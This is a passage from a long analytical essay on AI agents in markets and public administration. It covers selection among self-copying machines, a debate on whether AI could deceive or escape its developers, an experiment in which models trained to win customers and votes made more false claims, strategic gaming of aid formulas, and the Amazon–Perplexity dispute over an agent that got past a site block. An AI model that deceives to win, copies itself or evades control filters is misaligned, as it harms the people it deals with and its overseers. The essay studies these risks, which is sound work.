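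The theorem shows which equilibrium is stable, but not how quickly the economy would reach it. In the example, the most successful variant would take about 2,800 rounds to grow from one in a million to half the population, if its advantage stayed the same. If the largest error were 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would take about 276,000 rounds. Better monitoring could therefore protect people for a very long time, even though it doesn't change the theorem's conclusion.

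The result also depends on large errors being rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, firms would detect the 1% variant 5% of the time, and it would shrink by about 4% a round. For many measurements, it is reasonable to assume that errors become gradually less likely as they get larger, but a test with a sharp limit on error size could stop small variants.

The economist Tyler Cowen suggests other ways to change the model in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a Marginal Revolution blog post about an earlier draft. He first questions the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling both hardware and electricity doubles output. If costs rose as machines multiplied, it would be harder for the machines to keep reproducing. But rising costs would remove the variants' advantage only if they affected variants more than useful machines.

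Cowen also objects that, in the draft, people can only destroy the variants they detect, when they could offer machines better contracts. A contract could make up for a small chance of detection with a large penalty. In the example, the 1% variant gains a hundredth of a copy and has a 0.5% chance of detection, so a penalty worth more than two copies would deter a machine that responds to incentives. A machine that copies itself because of a software error wouldn't respond, though firms could keep records of its ancestry and scrap its relatives too. Finally, Cowen suggests that variants might reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of people.

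The assumption that matters most for today's agents is that each machine passes its own software to its copies. An AI company normally makes copies from a tested master file instead, so an error in one running copy doesn't spread unless it gets into that file.

### Who does the selecting?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will favour selfish AI. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, sets out his argument before criticising it. Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, their differences affect how many copies they leave, and the copies inherit those differences. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions, and that companies and governments will adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals. He expects these agents to "be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". An agent willing to deceive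 has all the options of an honest one, plus some that the honest one refuses.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same conditions. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they have often favoured obedient ones, so many breeds have become the opposite of selfish. AI companies likewise decide which models to train, copy and release, and they have reasons to reject disobedient ones. Selection tends to produce selfishness when nobody is steering it, as could happen if AI systems began to reproduce without human control. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous.

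Boudry and Friederich also use the history of aviation to argue that competition needn't make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and regulators set standards. The Lockerbie bombing in 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. But a crash is easy to see, whereas a shopper may never learn that her agent missed a better offer. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and its inner workings are largely hidden. They also warn that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight.

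In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a less reassuring paper in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They argue that people can lose control of AI even in breeder scenarios. Farmers mostly selected animals for traits that didn't affect human control, such as how much milk they gave. But AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive them or escape, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

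The paper also warns that imperfect control favours the agents that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a filter destroys 90% of unauthorised agents each round but always misses a variant that starts as one in a million of them. The variant survives each round at ten times the rate of the others, so it makes up half of the survivors after six rounds. The filter may have destroyed most of the agents, but the remaining ones are much harder to remove.

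Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to escape. Chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. He also rejects the paper's claim that selection by many users and companies looks more like ecology than breeding. Thousands of farmers with different preferences bred medieval crops, and the crops were still domesticated. Even if some agents escaped, he expects defenders to keep adapting, as they have with computer viruses.

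The chess example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while many agents can write code and use other computers. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites tests in which language models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting security weaknesses. It adds that developers can judge complex systems only by how they behave, so rare but catastrophic faults may escape testing. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

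Agents that copy themselves would evolve only if the copies differed in ways that they passed on, and competed over many rounds. Both sides want to ban the release of agents that replicate themselves, and they disagree mainly about how close such evolution is. That disagreement is hard to settle without an agreed measure. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) therefore proposes assessing whether an agent and the system around it have acquired the ingredients of evolution.

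### Agents trained to win

Selection by people can also harm the people agents deal with. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win customers, votes and attention, then checked whether the models had become less honest.

In the experiment, two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. Training reinforced the version that most of the simulated people preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what they would say about each version.

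El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on new items. GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harmful content, and human evaluators checked its accuracy. The results for the second training method include:

| Task and model | Wins against untrained model | False content before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
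| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't say so. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm.

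The exception, Llama on social media, became both more popular and more truthful, so winning attention doesn't always require more falsehoods. In sales, Qwen made more false claims but gained hardly any customers. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, so the trade-off is less clear-cut than the pairing suggests.

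The false claims also account for little of the gain in sales, unless GPT-4o missed many subtler exaggerations. Llama's rate of false pitches rose by 0.32 percentage points. Even if each additional false pitch had raised its chance of winning from 50% to 100%, this would account for only 0.16 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain. A company could probably remove the false claims and keep most of its new customers. But it would have to pay to check its pitches, and it might not bother if customers rarely noticed the falsehoods.

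In a test, real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This confirms that training on simulated customers can make pitches more persuasive to people, but it doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them. Nobody in the experiment received a product, so nobody could return it or leave a bad review. The experiment therefore left out much of the pressure that helped make airlines safer. It also used small models, so the size of the effect may differ in the much more capable models that companies use now.

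In the domestication debate's terms, these models were under full human control. People chose the goal and the training method, but the models still became less truthful in most of the tests. Boudry accepts that people can breed AI for harmful traits, and compares this to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. He attributes the harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution. El and Zou's experiment suggests that rewarding sales can increase deception even when nobody intends it.

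### When institutions stop needing people

Competition could also make companies and governments less responsive to people, even if every agent follows instructions. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" and argued that even gradual progress in AI could permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts this with a sudden loss of control to AI.

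Part of their argument is that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. Suppose training a worker costs a government $10 and raises her lifetime wages by $50. If the government taxes wages at 30%, it gets back $15 and has a financial reason to pay for the training. If AI can do most of the work and training raises her wages by only $20, the government gets back only $6 of its $10. It may still pay because voters insist, but it no longer profits.

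Companies would face similar pressure. A company that kept people in charge of decisions could lose customers to a rival whose agents decided faster and at lower cost. Each company might want to keep people involved but be unable to do so unless its rivals did too. Selection would then favour organisations that depend less on people, much as it favours machines that make more copies in Ely and Szentes's model.

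*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states may lose their incentive to look after citizens whose work has little economic value. Power could then concentrate among business executives, government officials and people who own capital. But the paper argues that there is little reason to expect those people to lose power too, unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers don't want. A few countries and companies are likely to dominate AI, and if their leaders were losing control, they would notice and could respond.

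This is a strong reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but most people could still lose much of their income and influence while a small group kept its power. Whether that happened would depend partly on who owned the AI companies, how governments taxed them and whether citizens could still enforce their rights.

The reply is also less convincing if many organisations compete. The leaders of a few companies might agree to keep people in charge, but an agreement among thousands would be harder to maintain. Leaders also have to understand what their agents are doing in order to correct them. In Ely and Szentes's model, people own everything and can unplug any machine, but they still lose everything because they can't tell which machines to unplug.

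## What happens when public decisions are automated and people's agents contest them?

Governments use scores and formulas to decide who gets a benefit and how much property tax someone owes. In automated governance, automated systems make or administer such decisions, wholly or partly. People's agents can contest these decisions as they haggle with shops, but people can't switch to a competing tax office, and what one person wins often comes from other members of the public.

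### Why the office moves the bar

Suppose an office gives $1,000 in aid to anyone who scores at least 60 on an accurate measure of need. Scores run from 0 to 99, with ten applicants at each score. Agents then learn to word applications in a way that raises an applicant's score by 10 points, and they charge $100 for this. Applicants who score 50 to 59 buy the help, and the office responds by raising the cutoff to 70.

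| | Bar at 60, no agents | Bar at 60, agents | Bar at 70, agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 50–59 | refused | pay $100, get aid | refused |
| Score 60–69 | get aid free | get aid free | pay $100, get aid |
| Score 70 or more | get aid free | get aid free | get aid free |
| Wrong decisions | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total fees | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The office is as accurate as it was before agents arrived, but 100 qualified people now pay for aid they used to get free. If later agents can add 20 points, the office will move the bar to 80 and 200 qualified people will have to pay.

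Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. People change the things a decision rule measures, and the decision-maker chooses the rule expecting this. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books do better. If it admitted pupils on this basis, parents could fill their attics with unread books.

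In a model by Hardt and colleagues, the decision-maker publishes a rule, and each person then decides whether acceptance is worth the cost of changing their data. The researchers found a fast method that gets as close as desired to the best accuracy any published rule can achieve. The method works when the cost splits into one part that depends on where a person starts and another that depends on where they end up, as the price of extra books does. For costs in general, they prove that no fast method can reliably come close to the best rule unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

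In a test on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, the method beat a standard classifier even when spammers changed their messages only a little and its assumptions about how hard those changes were to make were partly wrong. The test measured only accuracy, which may be enough for filtering spam, but an aid office also has to consider how much extra work the method creates for the people it is supposed to help.

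Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this side of the problem. They define the social burden as

the average, over all qualified people, of the lowest cost at which each could get accepted.

In the example, 400 people qualify. With the bar at 70, 100 of them have to pay $100, so the burden is $25 per qualified person. With the bar at 65, the burden falls to $12.50, but the office makes 50 wrong decisions. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of costs, any rule more accurate than the one the office would use if nobody gamed it also puts a higher burden on qualified people. They suggest that a relief organisation should often choose an intermediate bar, because disaster victims can't easily afford the burden and the organisation doesn't have the money to help everyone who games the rule.

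Moving the bar may still be justified, because at 60 the office gives $100,000 to people who don't qualify. If its budget is fixed, that leaves $100,000 less for people who do.

An office could instead keep its formula secret, but formulas leak. Colombia scored families from 0 to 100 to find the poorest, and urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) uses records covering about 18 million people. After local officials learned the formula in the late 1990s, far fewer families scored just above 47 than just below it. In some municipalities, unusually many families had almost identical answers, and 97% of them scored below 47.

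Household surveys in which nobody had a reason to cheat showed no such drop. The drop was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that politicians traded eligibility for votes. The case is good evidence that people exploit a known formula when they have something to gain, but applicants weren't the main culprits. Agents could give every applicant the knowledge of the formula that only officials had in Colombia.

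Some researchers account for expected gaming when they design the formula. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) estimates how people will respond to a rule, uses those estimates to choose the rule, and tests the method in Kenya with an app that imitated digital loans. But the estimates can go out of date. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) points out that this year's rule affects how much next year's applicants will have to pay to game it. For instance, a passing score of 70 creates a market for agents that can add 20 points to an applicant's score.

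### When only some applicants can game the rule

Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, assume that gaming costs one group more than another. In their model, the office accepts some unqualified people from the group with lower costs and refuses some qualified people from the other group. They also show that subsidising help for the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off.

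Suppose that 40% of the aid applicants at each score can buy an agent's help for $100 and the other 60% can't afford any. With the bar at 60, the office wrongly accepts 40 people. At 70 it would wrongly refuse 60 people, so it leaves the bar at 60. Then it subsidises agents for the poorer group, which cuts their price to $50. Everyone can now use an agent to add 10 points, so the office can move the bar to 70 and make no mistakes. But the 60 poorer applicants who score 60 to 69 without an agent now pay $50 each for aid they used to get free. The better-off applicants lose too, and no applicant gains.

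*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) reports a more hopeful result for subsidies that make it cheaper to improve than to cheat. For example, a lender might help applicants pay down their debts rather than hide them. In that model, large enough subsidies narrow the gap between groups. Such subsidies are less useful for poverty aid, because nobody should have to become poorer to qualify.

Stricter rules can also widen gaps between groups, even when meeting them is equally hard for everyone. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the score required for a loan therefore forces a larger share of creditworthy black applicants than white ones to improve their scores. The size of this extra burden depends on the study's assumption about how hard it is to raise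 a score.

### When everyone's tax assessment falls

Suppose a town has 1,000 identical houses, each assessed at $300,000, and needs $6 million in property tax. The tax rate is 2% and each owner pays $6,000. Then every owner's agent appeals and wins a 10% cut, to $270,000. The town still needs $6 million, so it raises the rate by 11%:

$6 million / (1,000 × $270,000) = 2.22%.

Each owner still pays $6,000, plus the agent's fee. But nobody can save money by refusing to appeal:

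| How many other owners appeal | Tax for an owner who appeals | Tax for an owner who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,400 | $6,000 |
| Half | $5,684 | $6,316 |
| All | $6,000 | $6,667 |

An agent is worth about $600 to an owner whose neighbours don't appeal, and more to one whose neighbours do. This is the same adoption dilemma as in contests, except that the owners who don't appeal pay for the savings of those who do. If everyone appealed and the town had to keep its rate at 2%, each owner would save $600, but the town would have $600,000 less to spend on them.

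Appeals are more useful when the initial assessments are unequal. If the town had assessed one of these houses at $400,000 by mistake, its owner would pay about $2,000 too much, and a successful appeal would return that money at a cost of about $2 to each neighbour.

The people with the most to gain from appealing don't always appeal. In *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024) report that minority homeowners in the US pay a disproportionate share of property tax but appeal less. Many owners who do appeal hire a professional, and according to *Gender Bias and Property Taxes* (2024), these human agents often represent large numbers of clients before the same Texas appeal boards. The think tank AEI expects software to extend this advantage to more homeowners, and argues in *The AI Revolution in Property Tax Assessment* that automatically completed appeals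 could help correct decades of unfair taxes on working-class homeowners.

*Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of help in Dallas County, Texas. The researchers mailed 45,200 postcards inviting people to a website, and 645 households took part. All got filing instructions, evidence for an appeal and information about their property. Half also got an AI chatbot, and 78% of those households used it. The chatbot raised the share who appealed without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%.

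Households with the chatbot spent about 17 minutes on the site instead of 12, and were more likely to upload their own evidence. The chatbot seems to have helped most with judgment, such as deciding which nearby houses made the best comparison. It had less effect on owners who had less education or cheaper homes, or who belonged to a minority. These differences are imprecise, but they all suggest a wider gap between these owners and others.

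The experiment is good evidence that an AI assistant leads more people to appeal, at least among the few who respond to a postcard. It doesn't yet show whether they paid less tax. The experiment's registered plan, *Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* (Holz, 2026), lists the success of appeals as something to examine later. Even a large saving for these households wouldn't show what happens when everyone has an assistant. That may happen soon. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* cites a survey in which 40% of Texas homeowners who appealed unassisted had already used a general AI tool such as ChatGPT.

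### More requests than officials can answer

A British columnist estimated that an agent could research and submit an appeal against his council tax band for about 12p (Computer Weekly). At that price, people can appeal whenever they have any chance of success, and congestion becomes a problem for public offices too.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) distinguishes surges in the number of requests from surges in their complexity. A limit of one appeal per household would reduce the number but wouldn't help an official who receives a 60-page appeal instead of a two-page one. The paper collects 84 possible cases from 11 jurisdictions, including freedom of information requests, court claims and responses to planning consultations (Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*).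 In these cases, public bodies or other credible observers blamed AI for a surge, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of how many people used AI.

It is hard to tell whether AI has caused the rise in claims at British employment tribunals. Claims against employers rose by 39% in a year, and the backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000 in the year to March, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. The backlog had reached about 70,000 by the end of June 2026. Judges say AI is making claims longer and more numerous, but describe the evidence as anecdotal (EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026)).

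A backlog hurts people with good claims as well as bad ones, whatever its cause. If a tribunal can decide 1,000 claims a month and receives 1,280, after a year 3,360 more people are waiting, and a new claimant waits more than three months longer than one who filed at the start of the year.

Public consultations can also lose a signal when AI writes people's responses, as employers did when AI began writing cover letters. If 500 residents object to a new housing estate because the lane beside it floods, their letters may no longer show how many of them cared enough to write. Officials can use software to summarise the responses, and a UK government department reports savings from a tool called Consult. A summary can preserve the point about flooding, but it can't show how many residents would have written without AI.

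### When more appeals are a good thing

A surge in requests can also mean that people are finally claiming what they are owed. Schmitz and colleagues count easier access to public services as a benefit. Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2020) found in *My Taxes are Too Darn High* that the difficulty of filing a tax protest affects who protests. Without agents, then, some people with good cases probably don't file and lose money that is theirs.

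Suppose an office's software refuses 1,000 claims worth $1,000 each, of which 100 are valid. Hearing an appeal costs the office $200. If only 5 of the 100 people with valid claims appeal, the other 95 lose a total of $95,000. If agents help all 100 appeal, the office has to pay the $100,000 it owes, plus $20,000 for the hearings.

The office then also has a reason to make fewer mistakes by checking claims more carefully. When few people appealed, a wrong refusal saved it an average of $940 compared with paying the claim at once, but when everyone appeals, a wrong refusal costs it an extra $200. The same reasoning applies to an insurer that uses software to deny claims.

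But if agents appeal all 1,000 refusals, the hearings cost $200,000 and recover only $100,000 for people who deserve it. So agents help most when they can identify bad cases and advise against appealing them. The Dallas chatbot's help with judgment is encouraging, but a supplier that earns a fee for every appeal has little reason to offer an agent that talks people out of appealing.

### Could agents share public resources fairly?

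Agents could also divide public resources without an official to score applications. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose giving every user the same amount of virtual currency, which their agents can use to bid for shared resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose "envy test" for a fair division is that nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own.

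Suppose two youth clubs share a council sports hall with 10 weekday sessions and 10 weekend sessions. Club A values a weekend session at 3 points and a weekday session at 1, while club B values a weekend session at 2 and a weekday session at 3. Each club's agent gets 100 credits, and each session costs 10.

| | Club A's value | Club B's value |
|---|---|---|
| Each club gets half of each kind | 20 | 25 |
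| A buys the weekend sessions, B the weekdays | 30 | 30 |
| What the club would get from the other's share | 10 | 20 |

Both clubs do better than they would with an equal split, and neither envies the other. They also don't have to spend anything on a contest, because the credits have no other use.

Even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may bid more effectively or get more use out of what it wins, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that people without agents would need some other way to have their preferences counted. Equal budgets can also be unfair to people with greater needs, such as a wheelchair user who can only use the most expensive sessions.

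The auction's result also depends on the accuracy of the agents' information. If B's agent wrongly bids as though its club shares A's preference for weekends, the two agents compete for the same sessions and may split both kinds evenly. Because of this mistake, B loses 5 points and A loses 10. Even a correct description of what people want may not be enough, since Hadfield and Koh cite research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences.

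Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, has suggested that agents could bargain on behalf of citizens at a scale that was never practical before. Suppose a café would earn $3,000 a month by staying open late, and the noise would cost each of its 100 neighbours $20. Opening late would produce a net gain of $1,000, but if each negotiation took $30 worth of people's time, negotiating with all 100 neighbours would use up $3,000. If agents could negotiate for almost nothing, the café could pay each neighbour $25 and everyone would gain.

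This works only if the agents are honest about how much the noise harms the neighbours. If each neighbour's agent claims a loss of $35, the café would have to pay $3,500, so it gives up. Agents make negotiation easier, but they don't remove the reason to exaggerate, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem about private values applies to them too. The outcome also depends on what rights each side has at the start. If the café may already open late without asking, it has no reason to pay anyone.

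It can also be harder to hold anyone accountable for a deal between agents. A neighbour can ask an official why the café got its permit, appeal against the decision and vote against the council, but if her agent accepted $25 in exchange for her quiet evenings, she may not know what it agreed to or whom to blame. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to make decisions too quickly for people to supervise in real time, and suggest requiring extra approval for high bids. Bargaining by agents therefore seems best suited to small matters that people can easily reverse, such as sports sessions. It is riskier for benefits or permits, where people need a decision they can challenge.

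### Taxing income that an agent chose

Agents can make it harder to judge a tax even when they don't contest it. Suppose a woman earns $30 an hour and pays 30% tax, so she keeps $21. If she chooses her own hours, she works until another hour of free time is worth $21 to her. A slightly higher tax might lead her to work an hour less, but she hardly minds losing that hour of work, because the pay she kept from it was worth about as much to her as the free time. Economists use this result to judge taxes from changes in people's incomes.

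Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, show how this reasoning fails when an agent chooses the hours. A delivery platform's agent might give her more shifts than she wants, while an overcautious assistant might turn down shifts she would have liked. They call the resulting gap the execution wedge. In money terms, it is

wedge = what she keeps from her last hour of work − what an hour of free time is worth to her.

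The table shows what happens if a higher tax leads her to work one hour less. It leaves out the extra tax on the hours she still works.

| Who chose her hours | Value of an hour of free time | Wedge | Her gain | Tax revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She did | $21 | $0 | $0 | −$9 | −$9 |
| An agent that overworks her | $27 | −$6 | $6 | −$9 | −$3 |
| An agent that turns down too much work | $15 | $6 | −$6 | −$9 | −$15 |

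All three cases can produce the same income and the same response to the tax, so the government can't use tax records to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best tax rate depends on the wedge. A higher rate does some good if agents overwork people, because it reduces their hours, but it makes the problem worse if agents find them too little work.

Five AI models also chose working hours in 4,500 runs. Each option listed the hours, after-tax income, unmet needs, fatigue and a score. When told to serve the worker, the models chose the highest-scoring option every time. When the instructions included a conflicting goal, Claude still mostly chose the best option, GLM mostly chose lower incomes, and GPT-mini mostly chose higher ones. Qwen chose lower incomes in some runs and higher ones in others.

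The runs show that the same goals can lead different models to make opposite errors, so a government couldn't apply one correction to everyone. They don't show that real platforms give their agents conflicting goals. But even a loyal agent may not rank options accurately. The models were much less reliable when they got a formula instead of the scores, and their rankings hardly matched the intended ones when they had only the basic facts about each option.

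A rough estimate of the wedge may be enough for a government to decide whether the tax is worthwhile. If audits showed that the platform's agent overworks her by $2 to $6 an hour, the total loss in the example would be $3 to $7.

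## Which rules could stop the erosion?

A rule has to address the cause of the loss. Frequent batch auctions reduce the reward for speed in trading, and limits on applications save employers reading time, but neither would help a shopper whose agent can't access the shop. People and companies also adapt to rules, for example by opening extra accounts to get around a limit.

| Cause of the loss | Possible rule | A way round it |
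|---|---|---|
| Shops block buyers' agents | A right to send an agent | Shops make their pages slow or confusing for agents |
| Competing sellers' software pools private data | A ban on pooling it | The software learns from public prices |
| Sellers set personal prices in secret | A notice next to the price | Sellers post the notice everywhere and people ignore it |
| An agent favours whoever pays its supplier | A duty of loyalty | The supplier hides the bias in a complicated ranking |
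| Some people have weaker agents | Free public agents | Richer people buy better ones |

### May a shop turn away a buyer's agent?

In the two-shop example, agents that compared prices pushed the price down from $80 to $60. That may never happen if shops can block the agents. A small shop that blocked them would lose their users to its rival, but a marketplace where people already do most of their shopping would risk much less.

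Amazon has tested how far American law lets it block other companies' AI agents. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent. When a user asks the agent to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the page from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow this. In August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

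The two companies disagree most about identification. A browser sends each website a line of text, the user-agent string, that identifies the visiting software. Comet's string didn't identify its agent, so Amazon couldn't easily tell the agent from a person. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon's lawyer Kaba accused Perplexity of intruding covertly. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

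Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon while the case continued, and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected there. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order and then cancelled it on 4 August.

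In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith explained that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the agent's help, and that Perplexity's servers never contact them. If Amazon's reading of the law were right, shoppers might face criminal charges for helping Perplexity get in. Smith also found only weak evidence that the agent harmed Amazon, and wrote that blocking it would impair consumer choice.

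The ruling doesn't give people a right to send an agent. Smith limited it to the facts of the case, left open whether Perplexity might be liable for harm in other ways, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the full court refused to rehear the case. The underlying case was still open in November.

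On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, and told Muse's users that unauthorised agents violated the terms of service the users had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rest on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. If Amazon is right about the login details, it has a good reason to block the agent. Its objection that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages is weaker, because a shopper who wants the cheapest kettle may be glad to avoid those pages. Amazon also has its own agents, so blocking outside ones leaves its customers with agents it controls.

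Even if buyers' agents had a right to enter websites, some sellers could still refuse to make them an offer. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, gives the example of a car dealer, who decides which prices to disclose and through which channels. An agent could read the dealer's public listings but get no answer when it asked for an offer. The article draws on an interview with the head of CarEdge, which sells automated negotiation to car buyers and would gain from a rule requiring dealers to answer.

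### Three ways to divide control

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether someone may use an agent inside her own account. They define a delegation right as her authority, which she can withdraw at any time, to have software do what she may already do there by hand. They compare control by the platform, control by the user, and certified delegation, under which a platform must admit agents that meet a standard and may refuse the rest.

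Suppose adapting an agent to a platform costs $45 and would create a gain of $60. If the platform has control, it can wait until the user and the agent's supplier have spent the $45 and then demand a share of the gain. Zhang and Xu divide gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. Here the user, the supplier and the platform can each prevent the whole gain, so each gets $20. The user and the supplier would together recover only $40 of their $45, so they don't adapt the agent, a problem economists call hold-up.

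If the user has control, she and the supplier keep the whole $60 and go ahead. But suppose the agent also exposes other people to $25 of fraud, which $10 of security work would prevent. The supplier doesn't bear the cost of the fraud, so it skips the work unless certification makes that work a condition of access.

| | Platform control | User control | Certified delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and supplier gain | $0 | $15 | $5 |
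| Other people lose | $0 | $25 | $0 |
| Total | $0 | −$10 | $5 |

The best regime depends on these numbers. If the fraud cost only $3, user control would produce a total of $12. If the security work cost more than $15, no agent would remain under certification. Zhang and Xu also conclude that no regime is always best. User control does better when users and agents create most of the value, and platform control does better when the main concern is security or other people's privacy. The dollar figures in their simulations are illustrative and don't estimate what any rule would be worth in a real dispute such as Amazon's.

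European banking has a similar rule. Since 2018, banks in the EU have had to let licensed payment companies use a customer's account if the customer agrees. A bank or a shop can still discourage outside software by making its systems awkward to use, so a regulator has to check how well access works in practice.

Zhang and Xu's standard includes the user's permission, records that others can audit, and limits on how fast the agent sends requests and how much data it collects. An agent could meet all of these and still recommend whatever earned its supplier the most. The certificate would protect platforms and bystanders, but the user would need other rules.

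### Rules on pricing

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in 2024, arguing that competing landlords were sharing private data through the software and using it to align their rents. Manchon and his co-authors note that the department treated the software's supplier as a party to the coordination. A settlement proposed in November 2025 bars RealPage from giving its models competitors' current non-public data and from training them on active leases.

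Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiment offers some support for restricting data, since prices were much lower when one of the two agents had less information about its rival's prices. But the settlement takes the same data from all of RealPage's customers, which may not have the same effect as giving one seller less.

RealPage's models can also learn a lot from the data the restriction still allows. If a flat let for $2,000 last year and public listings in the area have since risen by 3%, software can estimate that similar flats now let for about $2,060. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, language models kept prices high using only the posted prices and their own sales and profits. If landlords use current data to predict demand, the restriction could also make their predictions worse and leave more flats empty.

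Some states have gone further. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bars landlords from setting rents with software that collects and analyses several landlords' data. California's law, in effect since January 2026, applies to all industries. It forbids businesses to use shared pricing tools that draw on competitors' data, whether public or private, as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also forbids coercing a business into following a tool's recommended price. The law would still not apply to two shops that each run their own pricing agent and have no agreement between them.

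Since November 2025, New York has required most businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set her price to say so beside the price. The customer learns that the price is personal, but not whether other people pay less. A shopping agent could make better use of the notice by checking the price again without logging in, if the shop allows agents on its site.

The disclosure law would not have covered Instacart's price tests if, as the company said, it assigned prices at random and used no personal data. The investigation had found a dozen eggs at four prices, from $3.99 to $4.79, at one Safeway in Washington, D.C. Publicity was enough to stop the tests, which Instacart ended within two weeks of the report. In the same month, it agreed to pay $60 million to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The case was about how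 Instacart advertised free delivery and refunds and enrolled people in subscriptions, so the settlement didn't decide whether the price tests were legal.

Publicity works less well when prices stay high for everyone, because people have no lower price to compare them with. A marketplace could steer shoppers towards sellers who cut their prices without having to prove that sellers had agreed to keep prices high, but its operator would have to want lower prices.

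### What an agent owes its client

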